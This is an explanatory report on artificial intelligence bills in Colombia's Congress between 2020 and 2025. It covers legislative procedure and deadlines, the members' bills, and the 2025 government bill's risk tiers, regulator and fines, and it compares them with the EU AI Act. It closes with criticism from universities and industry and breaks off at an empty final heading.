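# Artificial intelligence bills in Colombia's Congress, 2020–2025

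## How Colombia makes laws, and the AI bills filed by members of Congress

Colombia has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI), meaning one that sets rules for AI systems in every sector, as the European Union's AI Act does. Between 2020 and 2025, members of Congress filed dozens of AI bills, and the government added one in 2025. Some were general, while others covered a single field, such as work, elections or impersonation. None of the general bills passed. On 9 June 2026, Senator Gustavo Moreno told a Senate committee that the country still had no regulatory framework for AI, according to the minutes in Congress's official gazette (*Gaceta del Congreso*, *Actas de Comisión*, 2026).

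Older rules fill part of the gap. Law 1581 of 2012 governs personal data, including data processed by AI systems. The government also issues policy documents through CONPES, its council for economic and social policy. These documents set goals and tasks for ministries but create no duties for companies. Congress has to pass a law to create such duties, and the procedure is long.

### From filing to signature

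Congress has two chambers, the Senate and the House of Representatives, and most bills can start in either. The 1991 Constitution sets out the procedure, and Law 5 of 1992, which contains Congress's internal rules, adds detail. A member or a minister files the text with a chamber's secretary, who gives it a number. Numbering restarts each legislative year, which runs from 20 July to 20 June. Senate Bill 442 of 2025, from the legislative year that ended in June 2025, is therefore older than Senate Bill 043 of 2025, from the one that began in July. A bill that crosses to the other chamber gets a second number there.

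The chamber's president sends the bill to one of seven specialised committees, depending on its subject. The Sixth Committee in each chamber handles communications, education, science and technology, and received most of the general AI bills. Labour bills go to the Seventh Committee and bills on fundamental rights to the First. The committee's leadership picks one or more members as rapporteurs (*ponentes*), who write the committee report (*ponencia*). The report explains the bill, usually proposes an amended text, and ends with a motion asking the committee to approve or shelve the bill. The committee cannot debate the bill until the gazette publishes this report.

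An ordinary bill then needs four favourable votes:

1. the first debate, in the committee of the chamber where the bill started;
2. the second debate, in that chamber's plenary, where all its members sit;
3. a debate in the corresponding committee of the other chamber;
4. a debate in the other chamber's plenary.

Each stage requires its own report. At least eight days must pass between the committee's vote and the plenary's. At least fifteen days must pass between approval in one chamber and the start of debate in the other. If the chambers approve different wordings, a small group of members from both agrees on a single text, and the two plenaries vote on it. The president then signs the bill, which makes it law, or returns it with objections.

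A committee may deliberate with a quarter of its members present, but it needs a majority present to vote. It may vote only on bills that it announced at an earlier session. The Senate's Sixth Committee has thirteen senators, so it needs seven to vote. On 2 June 2026, less than three weeks before the end of the legislative year, only five were present, too few to vote. The secretary read out the bills for the next session, including an AI bill, and the chair closed the meeting nineteen minutes after it had opened.

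### The deadlines, and two special routes

Congress archives any bill that has not passed its first debate by the end of the legislative year on 20 June, and the sponsors have to file it again and start over. A bill that has passed its first debate carries over into the next legislative year at the stage it has reached. The *Boletín Informativo LexTIC* (2025), a bulletin on technology bills from the Universidad Externado de Colombia's law faculty, cites article 190 of Law 5 for this rule. Under article 162 of the Constitution, Congress may not consider any bill in more than two legislative years.

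An ordinary bill filed on the first day of a legislative year has eleven months for its first debate and twenty-three months for all four, but a bill filed in May has only a few weeks for its first debate.

The Constitution requires a statutory law (*ley estatutaria*) for some subjects, such as the core of fundamental rights. Under article 153, more than half of all the members of each chamber must vote for a statutory bill, whereas an ordinary bill needs only a majority of those voting. Congress must also pass the bill within a single legislative year, and the Constitutional Court reviews the text before the president signs it.

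Sponsors of a general AI bill thus have to choose between the ordinary and statutory routes. Rules on AI can easily affect privacy, equality or due process, and if Congress regulates the core of those rights through an ordinary law, the Court may strike it down. The statutory route removes that risk but requires bigger majorities and allows half the time to pass the bill. Congress does sometimes pass statutory bills. In a March 2024 survey of pending bills, the law firm Pérez-Llorca (2024) noted that a new electoral code, a statutory bill first filed in 2022, had passed Congress and was due for review by the Court. The code would have given the national registry office a directorate for data analytics and AI.

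The president can speed up the ordinary route by sending a message of urgency, which obliges a chamber to decide on a bill within thirty days under article 163 of the Constitution and article 191 of Law 5. The government can also ask the committees of both chambers to hold the first debate together. Members of Congress have no equivalent power, so their bills can be sped up this way only if the president chooses to help. A committee report in the Gaceta del Congreso (2025) records that a message of urgency was requested for the government's 2025 bill on 8 September 2025.

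### The general bills of 2020 to 2024

The table lists the main bills filed by members, with each bill's last recorded stage and Congress's deadline to act. All are general except Senate Bill 130, which concerns work, and Senate Bill 091, which concerns one type of AI.

| Bill | Main content | Last recorded stage | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| House 021 of 2020 | Public policies on AI | Filed | All debates by 20 June 2022 |
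| Senate 059 of 2023 | Policy guidelines, register, codes of ethics | Awaiting second debate, March 2024 | All debates by 20 June 2025 |
| Senate 091 of 2023 | Disclosure of generative AI | Awaiting first debate, March 2024 | First debate by 20 June 2024 |
| Senate 130 of 2023 | AI and work | Report for second debate, June 2024 | All debates by 20 June 2025 |
| House 200 of 2023 | Human-rights limits, bans, penalties | Awaiting first debate, March 2024 | First debate by 20 June 2024 |
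| House Statutory 154 of 2024 | Human-rights limits, changes to data law | Public hearing, September 2024 | All debates by 20 June 2025 |
| House 098 of 2025 | Framework on ethics, rights and mental health | Awaiting referral to committee, August 2025 | First debate by 20 June 2026 |
| Senate 042 of 2025 | Promotion and responsible use | First debate begun but not finished, 9 June 2026 | First debate by 20 June 2026 |

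House Bill 021 of 2020 is the earliest of the AI bills. The thesis *La inteligencia artificial en Colombia* examines how far the policies in this bill and two CONPES documents, from 2018 and 2019, could deal with the legal and ethical questions that AI raises in the public sector. The concern there was what the state might do with its citizens' data. Bills focused mainly on private companies only after chatbots had come into general use.

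By March 2024 four bills devoted to AI were pending, and Pérez-Llorca's comparison shows that they had little in common. Senate Bill 059 of 2023 set out guidelines for public policy, based on principles such as human authority, the common good and safe design. Anyone responsible for developing or using AI would have had to register their developments and adopt a code of ethics. The bill prohibited certain activities but named no body to monitor compliance and contained no penalties of its own. It also defined AI as a "scientific discipline" that creates programs comparable to the human mind. That definition is of little use in a statute, because a company can register a system or a model but can hardly register a discipline.

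Senate Bill 091 of 2023 was narrower. It was the only one of the four to define generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or audio. Its main provision would have required people and organisations that use such tools in business or academic work to disclose which type of AI they had used and for what purpose. The bill contained no prohibitions, supervisory body or penalties.

House Bill 200 of 2023 went the furthest of the four bills. Its sponsors wanted to hold AI to human-rights standards, and it applied to any person or company that planned to develop, use or implement the technology. Before doing so, they would have had to publish an assessment of the risks to fundamental rights and obtain users' consent both to those risks and to the handling of their data. These were heavy demands for so broad a group. Read literally, the bill would have required a shopkeeper to publish a risk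 assessment before using a chatbot. An employer who eliminated a job because of AI would have had to move the worker to a post at least as good. The bill also provided for a register of models, a list of prohibited activities and a supervisory body, and it was the only one of the four with its own system of penalties.

The bill was still waiting for its first debate in March 2024. Statutory Bill 154 of 2024 appears to be its successor. Its title lists the same aims of defining AI, adjusting it to human-rights standards and limiting its development and use, and adds a partial reform of Law 1581 on personal data. Law 1581 is a statutory law, which was reason enough to use the more demanding statutory procedure. The House First Committee held a public hearing on the bill on 30 September 2024, officially recorded in the Gaceta del Congreso's *Audiencia Pública Número 05 de 2024* (2024). Because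 a statutory bill cannot carry over to the next legislative year, it had to pass all four debates by 20 June 2025.

The deadlines also meant that none of the 2023 bills could remain before Congress after 20 June 2025. A year later, senators still said the country had no framework. The Externado bulletin, which covers bills up to 6 August 2025 with particular attention to AI, lists eight technology bills carried over from the previous legislative year, none of them a general AI bill.

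Senate Bill 059 may have come closest to becoming law. In June 2026, Senator Esteban Quintero of the right-wing opposition party Centro Democrático told the Sixth Committee that an AI bill of his had passed the committee but failed in the Senate plenary about a year earlier for lack of a quorum. Quintero did not name the bill, but Bill 059 fits the description because it had passed its first debate and its two-year limit expired in June 2025.

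### The bill on AI and work

Senate Bill 130 of 2023 is the best documented of the members' earlier bills. Four senators and three representatives of Centro Democrático filed it on 6 September 2023, and it went to the Senate's Seventh Committee two weeks later. One of the sponsors, Senator Honorio Henríquez, became its sole rapporteur. The committee approved it by eleven votes to none on 7 May 2024 (Henríquez Pinedo, 2024, *Ponencia para segundo debate Proyecto de Ley No. 130 de 2023*).

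Pérez-Llorca's summary of the original text lists four main duties for public bodies and companies that use AI. They would have had to tell job applicants about algorithms in the selection process, give human judgement priority over AI when evaluating staff, train employees to use AI, and protect employees' data. The text was less strict on dismissals. Its article on robotic process automation (software that takes over repetitive office tasks) provided that employers "may" retrain workers and change their functions to keep as many jobs as possible, whereas House Bill 200 would have required them to find the worker another post.

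The vote was unanimous partly because the rapporteur was willing to accept amendments from other parties. Senator Nadia Blel, a Conservative, obtained changes to the articles on training and on data. Senator Martha Peralta, from the left-wing governing coalition Pacto Histórico, rewrote the article on automation and proposed a new one, which Henríquez Pinedo added to the text for the second debate. The new article required conformity and impact assessments, covering effects on the economy and labour rights, before any decision to develop, deploy or distribute an AI system. Employers could use a system only if its benefits exceeded its impact. This added an obligation resembling the European approach to a modest labour bill from the right, though the text did not specify who would check the assessments.

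The gazette published the report for the second debate on 12 June 2024, eight days before the legislative year ended. Because the bill had passed its first debate, it could carry over and had one more year for the three remaining votes, but it did not become law. In 2026 Centro Democrático proposed a new text on harmonising AI with work, *Proyecto de Ley Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), which again argues that repetitive office jobs are disappearing before manual ones and that legislation is needed soon.

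### The bills of 2025

Members of Congress filed more AI bills in the legislative year that began on 20 July 2025. Three House members, Olga Lucía Velásquez, Gloria Liliana Rodríguez and Wilmer Castellanos, filed House Bill 098, a general framework for the development, use and supervision of AI. Its statement of purpose included mental health and emotional wellbeing alongside ethics, human rights, equity and sustainability. Senator Sonia Bernal filed Senate Bill 126, which would have created a standing committee of Congress for the development and regulation of AI. House Bill 081, with sponsors from several parties, proposed a similar body for science, technology and future studies. Neither of these two bills would have regulated anyone outside Congress.

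Senate Bill 042 of 2025 got further. It came from four members of MIRA, a small party with roots in an evangelical church: Senators Manuel Virgüez, Carlos Eduardo Guevara and Ana Paola Agudelo and Representative Irma Luz Herrera. The committee's minutes also list Quintero as an author. Guevara and Quintero became the rapporteurs, and their favourable report, the Gaceta del Congreso's *Informe de ponencia para primer debate del Proyecto de Ley Número 42* (2025), dates from that November. The Sixth Committee voted on it seven months later.

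Guevara presented the bill on 9 June 2026 and said it did not aim to regulate. It was meant to support small firms, researchers and a domestic semiconductor industry, and to create a National AI Council to coordinate public policy. Guevara believed the government's CONPES policy on AI had not been carried out because there was no institution to do so. The bill also provided for incentives, financing, centres of excellence and pilot projects, and placed some obligations on developers and distributors of AI systems.

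The rapporteurs accepted seven amendments, most of which narrowed the bill. One limited the council to advice and coordination, with no power to inspect, sanction or issue binding rules. Another denied it staff and a budget of its own. A third deleted an article. A fourth made obligations vary with each actor's real control over a system and ruled out any general duty to monitor content. The only substantive addition was a risk-based approach in the bill's principles, under which measures would depend on how much harm a system could do to rights, safety or democracy. However, the bill did not define categories of risk, and the council would have had no power to enforce them.

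Even the bill's supporters saw its purpose differently. Moreno and Senator Guido Echeverri both voted yes but gave opposite reasons. Moreno backed it because Colombia needed "red lines" on what people may do with AI, and gave the faked voices and images of the presidential campaign then under way as an example. Echeverri, who spoke next, backed it because it did not attempt to regulate.

The first roll call on the report's motion produced six votes, one short of a quorum. After a recess, a seventh senator arrived and the motion passed. The committee then had to approve the articles, but the seventh senator had left by then. With only six votes, the chair suspended the session, and Moreno asked for the vote to resume the next day. The bill had eleven days left to complete its first debate. Guevara had already told colleagues of hoping to continue work on the text in the next legislative year,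 and had promised to keep pushing the subject then if the committee again lacked a quorum.

### Sectoral bills, and why the counts differ

Alongside the general bills, members filed many that regulate AI in one field or mention it in passing. House Bill 156 of 2023 would have replaced the data protection regime. It would have required organisations that use AI to prioritise anonymising personal data and to assess the impact on privacy. It would also have required the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, the consumer and data protection authority, to keep a list of prohibited AI technologies. Senate Bill 396 of 2025 would have guaranteed that customers could talk to a human and not only to automated systems. At least one sectoral bill passed. Senate Bill 225 of 2024, now Law 2502 of 2025, increases the penalty for impersonating someone when the offender uses AI. It changes one article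 of the Criminal Code, a far smaller task than creating a framework for the whole economy.

The number of AI bills depends on what counts as one. Pérez-Llorca's March 2024 survey includes four bills devoted to AI, or seven counting the electoral code, the data protection bill and the bill on impersonation. A May 2025 count found 23. In March 2026, a database at the Universidad de los Andes showed 28 pending bills on matters associated with AI, a deliberately broad criterion. Three months later, in unprepared remarks, Moreno put the number at about fifteen and said their subjects included traffic and the courts.

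A legislative year ended between the counts of 23 and 28, removing bills that had missed their deadline and bringing in new ones, so the difference does not mean that five bills were added in ten months. A total of bills filed over several years is also different from a count of bills alive on a given day. Long lists can include many refiled bills. The government bill has three numbers, Senate 442, Senate 043 and House 324, for what is essentially one proposal in two versions, and House Bill 200 and Statutory Bill 154 look like another such pair.

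## The case for a general law: the government bill of 2025

On 7 May 2025, the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MinCiencias) and the Ministry of Information and Communications Technologies (MinTIC) filed Senate Bill 442, the first general AI bill with the government's backing. MinCiencias led the work. The two ministries filed a revised version on 28 July as Senate Bill 043, which received the number 324 in the House.

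### The sponsors' argument

By then, the government had issued a CONPES document on AI in 2019, an ethical framework in 2021 and a second CONPES document, number 4144, in 2025. Colombia had also adopted the AI principles of the OECD and UNESCO. The sponsors complained that none of these policies was binding. In a committee report published in the Gaceta del Congreso (2025) on 16 June, the rapporteurs for the May bill wrote that the bills introduced by members of Congress had not filled this gap because each covered only part of the subject.

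The ministries also argued that citizens lack protection from automated decisions in health, justice, education, policing and finance. People often cannot find out how an algorithm reached its result, and may have no way to get a human to review it. The statement of reasons in MinCiencias' *Por medio del cual se regula la inteligencia artificial en Colombia* (2025), the text filed in May, gives medicine as an example. AI can diagnose illness and suggest treatment, but it processes very sensitive data and can weaken the patient's consent and the doctor's control over the final decision. The ministries argued that a law would let people go to the authorities to defend their rights.

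The rapporteurs called these risks concrete and not hypothetical, but their justification names no Colombian who suffered harm. The closest local case in the report is ruling T-323 of 2024, in which the Constitutional Court examined the use of ChatGPT in drafting a judicial decision and held that AI cannot replace a judge's reasoning. The ruling supports the sponsors' concern, but it also shows courts can set some limits on AI under the existing Constitution.

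The bill was meant to give companies certainty. The rapporteurs said that nobody knew who must pay when an automated decision causes damage, and that investors and researchers faced unclear rules. The bill would have reduced that uncertainty only slowly. It would have applied as soon as it became law, including to systems already in use, but MinCiencias would have had 24 months to write the technical details. Until then, companies would have had duties without knowing exactly how to meet them.

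The rapporteurs also cited a worldwide move towards binding rules, but they overstated the evidence for it. They listed Brazil as having approved an AI law in December 2024, when only its Senate had passed the bill.

### Who drafted and signed it

On 19 March 2025 the science minister, Yesenia Olaya, and the ICT minister, Julián Molina, showed a 35-article draft to members of Congress who were promoting their own AI bills. According to MinTIC (2025), the draft included many of the ideas in those bills after a series of working sessions. Molina said the two chambers and the government had agreed on it.

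The ministries did not say which provisions came from which bill, but the May text defines AI as a "scientific discipline", as Senate Bill 059 of 2023 did. It also has a list of prohibited systems, a supervisory authority and duties towards workers whose jobs AI changes, all of which appeared in House Bill 200 of 2023.

Not everyone joined the agreement. Members of the governing Pacto Histórico and its ally Comunes signed the May bill, along with Greens, Liberals, Conservatives, members of the Partido de la U and a holder of one of the seats reserved for conflict zones. Nobody from Centro Democrático or MIRA, the parties behind several of the members' bills, appears on the signature pages.

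Three ministers, nine senators and twenty representatives filed the July version, according to the later committee report in the Gaceta del Congreso (2025) of 12 December. The third minister was José Daniel Rojas, the education minister. Senator Sonia Bernal and Representative Olga Lucía Velásquez signed it, although both also filed AI bills of their own that legislative year. Senator Pedro Flórez of Pacto Histórico was a sponsor and a rapporteur of both versions, so the two committee reports reflect a sponsor's view of the bill.

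### Scope and risk tiers

The July text has 41 articles. Article 2 applies to any person or organisation, public or private, that takes part in any stage of an AI system's life, from design to everyday use, if at least one of four conditions holds:

- someone develops, trains or uses the system in Colombia;
- the system has legal, economic, social or environmental effects on people or organisations there;
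- it uses data, works or other information from people or organisations based there;
- it depends on databases, storage or other essential inputs from Colombia.

This scope is so broad that the law would cover a foreign company that trained a model on a Colombian newspaper's website, even if nobody in Colombia used the model. The June rapporteurs had tried to limit the law to systems with "substantial and direct effects" in the country. They thought the May wording could cover cloud providers with little control over a system and breached the constitutional principle of territoriality. The ministries did not keep that limit in July.

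The bill follows the rapporteurs' advice to separate the actors by role. Article 4 makes the developer responsible for technical quality, reducing bias and disclosing the system's limitations. The provider, which sells the system or puts it into operation, must first ensure that it complies with the rules and must explain its intended use. The deployer (*implementador*), the company or public body that uses the system for a particular purpose, is responsible for its configuration, operation and supervision. One organisation can have more than one role.

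Article 5 sorts systems into four tiers according to their use, their context, and the severity and likelihood of harm.

| Tier | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical risk | Harmful subliminal manipulation; abusive social scoring by public authorities; live biometric identification in public places without a court order | Not permitted for general use |
| High risk | Hiring, school admissions, public benefits, courts, policing, critical infrastructure | Conformity assessment, risk management, transparency and human supervision |
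| Specific transparency duties | Chatbots; deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or that content is artificial |
| Minimal or no risk | Everything else | Voluntary codes of conduct |

The article allows exceptions to the ban on top-tier systems for scientific research and for technical pilots "with high public value", provided that there is independent ethical supervision, strict traceability and control, an impact assessment and a legitimate purpose defined in advance. A pilot can involve members of the public, so this exception can apply outside the laboratory. The examples in the table are only systems that "may" be classified as critical.

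The article names high-risk areas and leaves MinCiencias to list the specific uses after a public consultation. Those areas do not include credit scoring, although the rapporteurs had named financial services among the fields where opaque decisions threaten citizens. The ministry could add credit scoring later, so a bank could not tell from the bill whether its scoring system would be high-risk.

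Under article 6, the deployer of a high-risk system must assess its impact before using it and after any substantial change, and must review the assessment at least once a year. The document has to cover:

- the system and its purpose;
- possible risks, including discrimination;
- measures to reduce them;
- the quality and representativeness of the data;
- performance and accuracy;
- transparency and explainability;
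- human supervision and continuous monitoring.

The article does not require the deployer to publish the assessment or send it to anyone.

### MinCiencias as the authority

Article 7 makes MinCiencias the National AI Authority. It could issue technical standards, set extra requirements for high-risk systems and make "binding recommendations" when someone broke the rules. Its opinion on a system's level of risk would also be binding, but it could not itself suspend a system or fine a company. Those powers would stay with the authorities that already supervise each sector, such as the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce. Where no sector authority exists, MinCiencias could only guide, support and evaluate, so the bill leaves it unclear who would impose a fine.

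Two advisory bodies would support the ministry. The first is a coordination committee chaired by MinCiencias, with seven other government bodies and two representatives each from universities, business and civil society. It would meet at least twice a year and report to Congress, but its guidelines would not be binding. The health and justice ministries would have no seat on it, even though medical devices and courts are among the high-risk areas. The second is a council of experts, whose functions the government would define later.

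The bill also provides for regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new systems under temporary, controlled conditions. A technical committee coordinated by MinCiencias would oversee them, and each trial would need a binding plan with safeguards and evaluation criteria. The committee could suspend or end a trial if serious risks emerged. Article 14 makes developers liable for harm to third parties only if they departed from the plan. It does not specify who would compensate a person harmed in a trial that followed the plan.

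### Copyright, education and work

Article 19 of the July text requires developers to have the rights holder's express consent, or another valid legal basis, before they use protected works. Using a person's voice or image always requires prior authorisation. The May bill had no rule on training data, and its statement of reasons described easier access to works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, as a global trend. The July text contains no exception for mining.

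The education chapter covers every level from early schooling to university. It provides for teacher training, lessons on data science and digital ethics, and specialised courses with SENA, the national vocational training service.

Under Article 27, employers whose AI systems could displace workers or substantially change their jobs would have to draw up plans for retraining, redeployment or training. The labour ministry would check compliance. The article goes further than Senate Bill 130 of 2023 but, unlike House Bill 200, does not guarantee anyone a new post.

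### Penalties

Under the bill, authorities would first offer guidance and ask for improvements, except in cases such as serious harm, intent or imminent risk. After that, they could fine a private company or person up to 3,000 monthly minimum wages, suspend the activity for up to 24 months, or close the system and block access to it in Colombia. They could not fine public bodies, and cases against those would go to the Procuraduría, the office that disciplines public officials.

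At the 2025 minimum wage of 1,423,500 pesos, the cap is about 4,270 million pesos, or just over one million US dollars at 4,000 pesos to the dollar. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. The fixed amount alone is nearly forty times the Colombian cap. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros, the European maximum would be 700 million euros.

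The bill's provision on fines is modeled on Law 1581, Colombia's personal data law, which uses almost the same words but caps fines at 2,000 minimum wages instead of 3,000. As under that law, authorities could fine a company repeatedly while the breach continued. For a large foreign company, losing access to the Colombian market would probably matter more than the fine.

### From May to December

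The July text shifted from prohibition towards promotion. The ministries added "competitive and innovative" to the title and economic growth to the aims. In a public leaflet in May, *Proyecto de Ley Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia* (2025), MinTIC had promised to prohibit what was dangerous. MinCiencias' guide to the July text, *ABC del Proyecto de Ley de Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia*, says instead that critical systems would undergo prior review "without advance prohibition". Article 5 itself is stricter and does not permit these systems for general use.

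The rewrite also removed some serious drafting errors. The May list of high-risk systems included any machine able to move or work even partly on its own, which would cover a robot vacuum cleaner. It put AI used for terrorism in the same tier, to be regulated rather than banned. The May text also referred to documents that companies had submitted to register their systems, although no article created a register.

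| Subject | May 2025 | July 2025 | December 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 37 | 41 | 37 |
| Top tier | Prohibited | Critical, with exceptions | As in July |
| Impact assessment | Required, but contents not defined | Separate article with seven items | As in July |
| Who can stop a system | MinCiencias, directly or through other authorities | Other authorities | As in July |
| Sandbox for high-risk systems | Optional | Optional | Compulsory |
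| Criminal law | Government to propose reform within 12 months | Same, limited to serious misuse | Deleted |
| When a breach counts as an offence | At once | If it continues after a warning or guidance | At once, with penalties as a last resort |
| Maximum fine | 3,000 monthly minimum wages | Same | Same |

The December rapporteurs, Flórez and Representative Gerson Montaño, presented many of their changes as clarifications. They changed the definition of AI from a discipline to a set of technologies. After an opinion from the finance ministry, they made several promises of public support optional by replacing "will promote" with "may promote". They deleted an article on tax benefits because it did not make clear what the benefits were, and cut a passage on university curricula to protect university autonomy.

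Changing "may" to "must" in the article on sandboxes had a much larger effect, because every high-risk system would then have to go through a supervised trial. The only explanation in the Gaceta del Congreso is a short note that the provision "is not regulatory". Read literally, the new wording would require every hospital, school or employer with a high-risk system to go to a committee that did not yet exist and whose rules could take two years to appear.

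The rapporteurs also deleted the article on the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, but their introduction still described the agency as one of the bill's supervisors. The superintendence would have kept its powers under other laws. Another error remained from July. The list of offences includes the use of systems of "unacceptable risk", a category that article 5 does not contain.

### Comparison with the EU AI Act

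The December rapporteurs wrote that the four tiers adopt the European standards and that the bill does not copy foreign models. Both statements are partly true, because the tiers and many of the examples follow the AI Act closely but the rules that apply to them differ.

As adopted in 2024, the AI Act bans eight practices directly. The Colombian bill covers only some of them, leaving out, for instance, the mass collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work and in schools. Its clause on social scoring applies only to public authorities, while the European ban also covers companies. The AI Act does not apply to systems developed solely for scientific research, but it has no general exception for pilots of banned practices. Unlike the Colombian bill, the AI Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind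 most chatbots.

The two texts also assign duties differently. In the EU, most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, which must test the system, document it, have its conformity assessed and usually register it in a public database. Only some deployers, mainly public bodies and companies that provide public services, must assess the effects on fundamental rights. The Colombian bill requires an impact assessment from every deployer of a high-risk system, including a small company that uses software to sort job applications. It has much less detail on how the developer should prove that the system works.

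Supervision is more centralised in Europe, where each country must designate authorities with powers to investigate and an AI Office oversees general-purpose models. Colombia would have relied on a ministry without the power to fine and on existing authorities with other duties. The rules on sandboxes also differ. In Europe, participating developers remain liable for harm to third parties even if they follow the sandbox plan, but following it in good faith protects them from fines.

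### An example: a benefits system built abroad

Suppose a Canadian company builds a system that scores applications for a cash benefit, and a Colombian city buys it to decide which families qualify. The company sells directly to the city, so it is both developer and provider, and the city is the deployer. The law applies to the company and the city because the city uses the system in Colombia and the results affect people there.

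Article 5 includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits among its high-risk areas. Once MinCiencias had put this use on its list, the company would have to meet the requirements for conformity, risk management, transparency and human supervision before selling the system. It would also have to reduce bias and tell the city what the system can and cannot do. The bill does not say who would carry out the conformity assessment, and it does not require a foreign company to appoint a representative in Colombia. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU.

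The city would then write the impact assessment, for which it would need to know whether the training data represent Colombian families and how often the system makes mistakes. Much of this information is in Canada, and no article clearly obliges the company to hand it over, so the city would have to secure it in the purchase contract. Article 10, on public administration, also requires that the system be open to audit, that its decisions be understandable, and that officials remain responsible for them. Under the December text, the system would also have to go through a sandbox.

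A family that the system rejected could question the decision and ask for a review. The bill sets no deadline for an answer and gives the family no express right to see the impact assessment, so the family would have to rely on existing administrative law and rules on access to public information. If the system discriminated, MinCiencias could issue binding recommendations and the competent authority could suspend it. The company could be fined about one million dollars, and fined again if it did not correct the problem, while the city's case would go to the Procuraduría.

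## The objections from universities and industry

Critics of the government bill disagreed about whether Colombia needed a general AI law yet. A working group run by two universities wanted one, but with a different regulator, a firm list of prohibitions, and duties that matched each company's role. Others thought regulation could burden an AI sector that had barely started, and a technology association asked Congress to archive the bill.

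### The working group's proposals

The Universidad de los Andes and the Universidad Externado have run the multi-stakeholder working group (Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor) since October 2023. More than 500 people from government, the courts, companies, unions, civil society and universities took part in its first twelve sessions. At the eleventh, on 29 October 2025, participants drafted proposals for Congress for the first time, working on the July text of the government bill.

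The session took place on Zoom and lasted nearly four hours. More than 200 people registered, 135 joined at the start and 35 stayed to the end. Participants split into eight breakout groups, most of which discussed one chapter of the bill for about an hour and a half. A spokesperson for each group then had five minutes to present its conclusions. Nobody signed up for the group on definitions. Participants could also send written proposals until 19 March 2026.

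A week later the coordinators, Juan David Gutiérrez of Los Andes and Sandra Ortiz of the Externado, sent the results to the Sixth Committees of both chambers as the *Intervención ciudadana colectiva de la Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor* (2026). Gutiérrez wrote the document, using the AI model Claude to help sort the contributions by article. The document labels each proposal as an individual view or a group consensus, which means that the people in one online room agreed. The 500 participants never voted, and those at the session spoke for themselves, not their employers.

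The breakout group on risk proposed a "hybrid" model combining risk management duties with a closed list of forbidden practices, such as social scoring by the state. Its members insisted that Colombia should not simply copy the European rules. They cited Colombian companies' anti-money-laundering systems, which in their view work but have become too complicated. They disagreed on whether risk management should be compulsory from the start, and some wanted it to be voluntary for now.

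On copyright, participants wanted to delete the phrase that lets developers use protected works on a "valid legal basis" other than the owner's consent. The group on work wanted employers to assess the effect on jobs before installing an AI system, and unions to have a say in planning automation. One participant suggested a minimum share of human workers in companies that adopt AI, but others objected, and one called the idea "very intrusive". The group on penalties asked for a compulsory register of AI software, regular audits for bias and public reports of incidents. Another group drafted new chapters on gender equality, stress caused by technology at work, and elections.

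These additions would have made the 41-article bill much longer, yet one member complained that it was already meant to cover ethics, innovation, employment, sustainability, education and competitiveness without any order of priority. The submission lists the points of strongest agreement but does not recommend either a short law or a long one, so a member of Congress could have used it to argue for either.

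The submission also came late. The rapporteurs had filed their report almost four months earlier, on 3 December, after the session. The coordinators compared the two texts and found few matches, including the new definition of AI and a corrected term from competition law. The rapporteurs had not changed the regulator, the scope or the risk tiers.

### European rules without European resources

In *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act*, the lawyer Daniel Arias Rivera (2026) criticizes House Bill 025 of 2026, which members of Pacto Histórico filed after the government bill failed. Arias Rivera supports regulating AI according to risk, but objects that the European law relies on national authorities, technical experts, money and a market of hundreds of millions of people, none of which Colombia can acquire by copying the text. In Arias Rivera's view, the bill could leave local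 companies and public bodies with duties they cannot meet, while barely affecting the foreign developers of the most powerful systems.

Most of this applies equally to the 2025 bill, which also made MinCiencias the authority, let it decide which uses were high-risk and required impact assessments from local deployers. Arias Rivera's objection that the 2026 bill does not clearly cover foreign providers does not apply, because the 2025 bill's broad scope clearly included them. But the 2025 bill would have been difficult to enforce against them because it did not require them to appoint a representative in Colombia.

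Arias Rivera would start with the areas where AI can do the most serious harm to human rights, including health, justice, security, surveillance and public services, and would base each actor's duties on how much control it has over the technology. This law would be narrower than the government's, but still general.

### The case for waiting

The most careful argument for restraint predates the government bill. In July 2024 the Fundación para el Estado de Derecho, a rule-of-law organisation, published *Regulación de inteligencia artificial en Colombia* by Beatriz Botero Arcila (2024), a law professor and a founder of the organisation. The commentary concludes that House Bill 200 and Senate Bill 059 of 2023 were well meant but covered too much and left too much undefined.

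Botero Arcila notes that Colombian law already forbids violations of fundamental rights, whether or not someone uses AI to commit them. When AI is involved, however, victims and courts may be unable to tell that discrimination has occurred, or who caused it. Botero Arcila therefore argues that a law should make systems easier to examine and responsibility easier to assign. Most uses, such as recommending music or improving an industrial process, pose little risk, and compliance costs money. In a country with a young AI sector and few reported incidents, heavy rules could discourage useful systems without preventing much harm.

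The evidence on incidents is weak. If biased decisions are hard to detect, as Botero Arcila argues, a low number of reports is little evidence that they are rare. Colombia also had no general duty to report them.

The government bill addressed part of this criticism by sorting systems into risk tiers. But its principle on social and environmental wellbeing required everyone involved with an AI system, whatever the risk, to adopt practices for assessing social, cultural, economic and environmental impacts. In an individual comment to the working group, Gutiérrez called this burden disproportionate and wanted to limit it to high-risk systems. The December rapporteurs did not change the requirement.

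Industry's demands varied. In its comments, Asobancaria, the banking association, mostly asked for a more precise text and did not ask Congress to drop the bill. It wanted the bill to define a "substantial" change to a system, separate the tasks of its three new committees and correct a wrong cross-reference. It also warned that the lack of a reasonable transition period for existing systems could be unworkable.

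The software association Fedesoft has put more emphasis on skills. In the interview *El reto ya no es hablar de inteligencia artificial, sino de productividad* (Ceballos, 2026), its president, Ximena Duque, named training as the first barrier to AI in companies. That supports publicly funded courses, which the bill also promised, but it is not in itself a reason to avoid regulation.

A technology association asked Congress to archive the bill, according to Lozano (2026) in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley*, which does not name the association. The association argued that 91.8% of the country's companies are small or medium-sized and that only 2.4% of those use AI.

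### How many small companies use AI

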